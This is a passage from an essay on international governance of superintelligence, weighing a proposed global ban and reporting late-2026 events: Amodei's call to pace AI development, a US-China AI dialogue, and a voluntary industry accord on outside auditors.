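A ban on superintelligence avoids some of these problems. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so no country would have to give up a finished weapon, and the United States and China could stop training at the same time. The United States would still lose its lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the costs. Each country would also keep a veto on the Executive Council, which mattered so much to the Soviet Union, but the Council then couldn't act against either for breaking the rules. If one did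 break them, the other could still attack on its own, with the dangers of a war between nuclear powers.

### Talks in late 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators whether or not others followed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Amodei had moved some way from his 2024 plan for one coalition to get ahead, though an agreement to control the pace is a much smaller commitment than one to stop.

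The US and Chinese governments have also begun to talk about AI. On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments plan to hold their next exchange by November.

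Four days later, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as an agreement to "self-police." The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI.

These announcements don't limit how powerful an AI either country may build, or give either country the right to inspect the other's data centres. Scher and colleagues would begin their plan with measures to build confidence and make each side's work more visible. A channel for reporting incidents is a modest example. They expect the harder stages to wait until leaders are much more worried about superintelligence than they were when the draft appeared.
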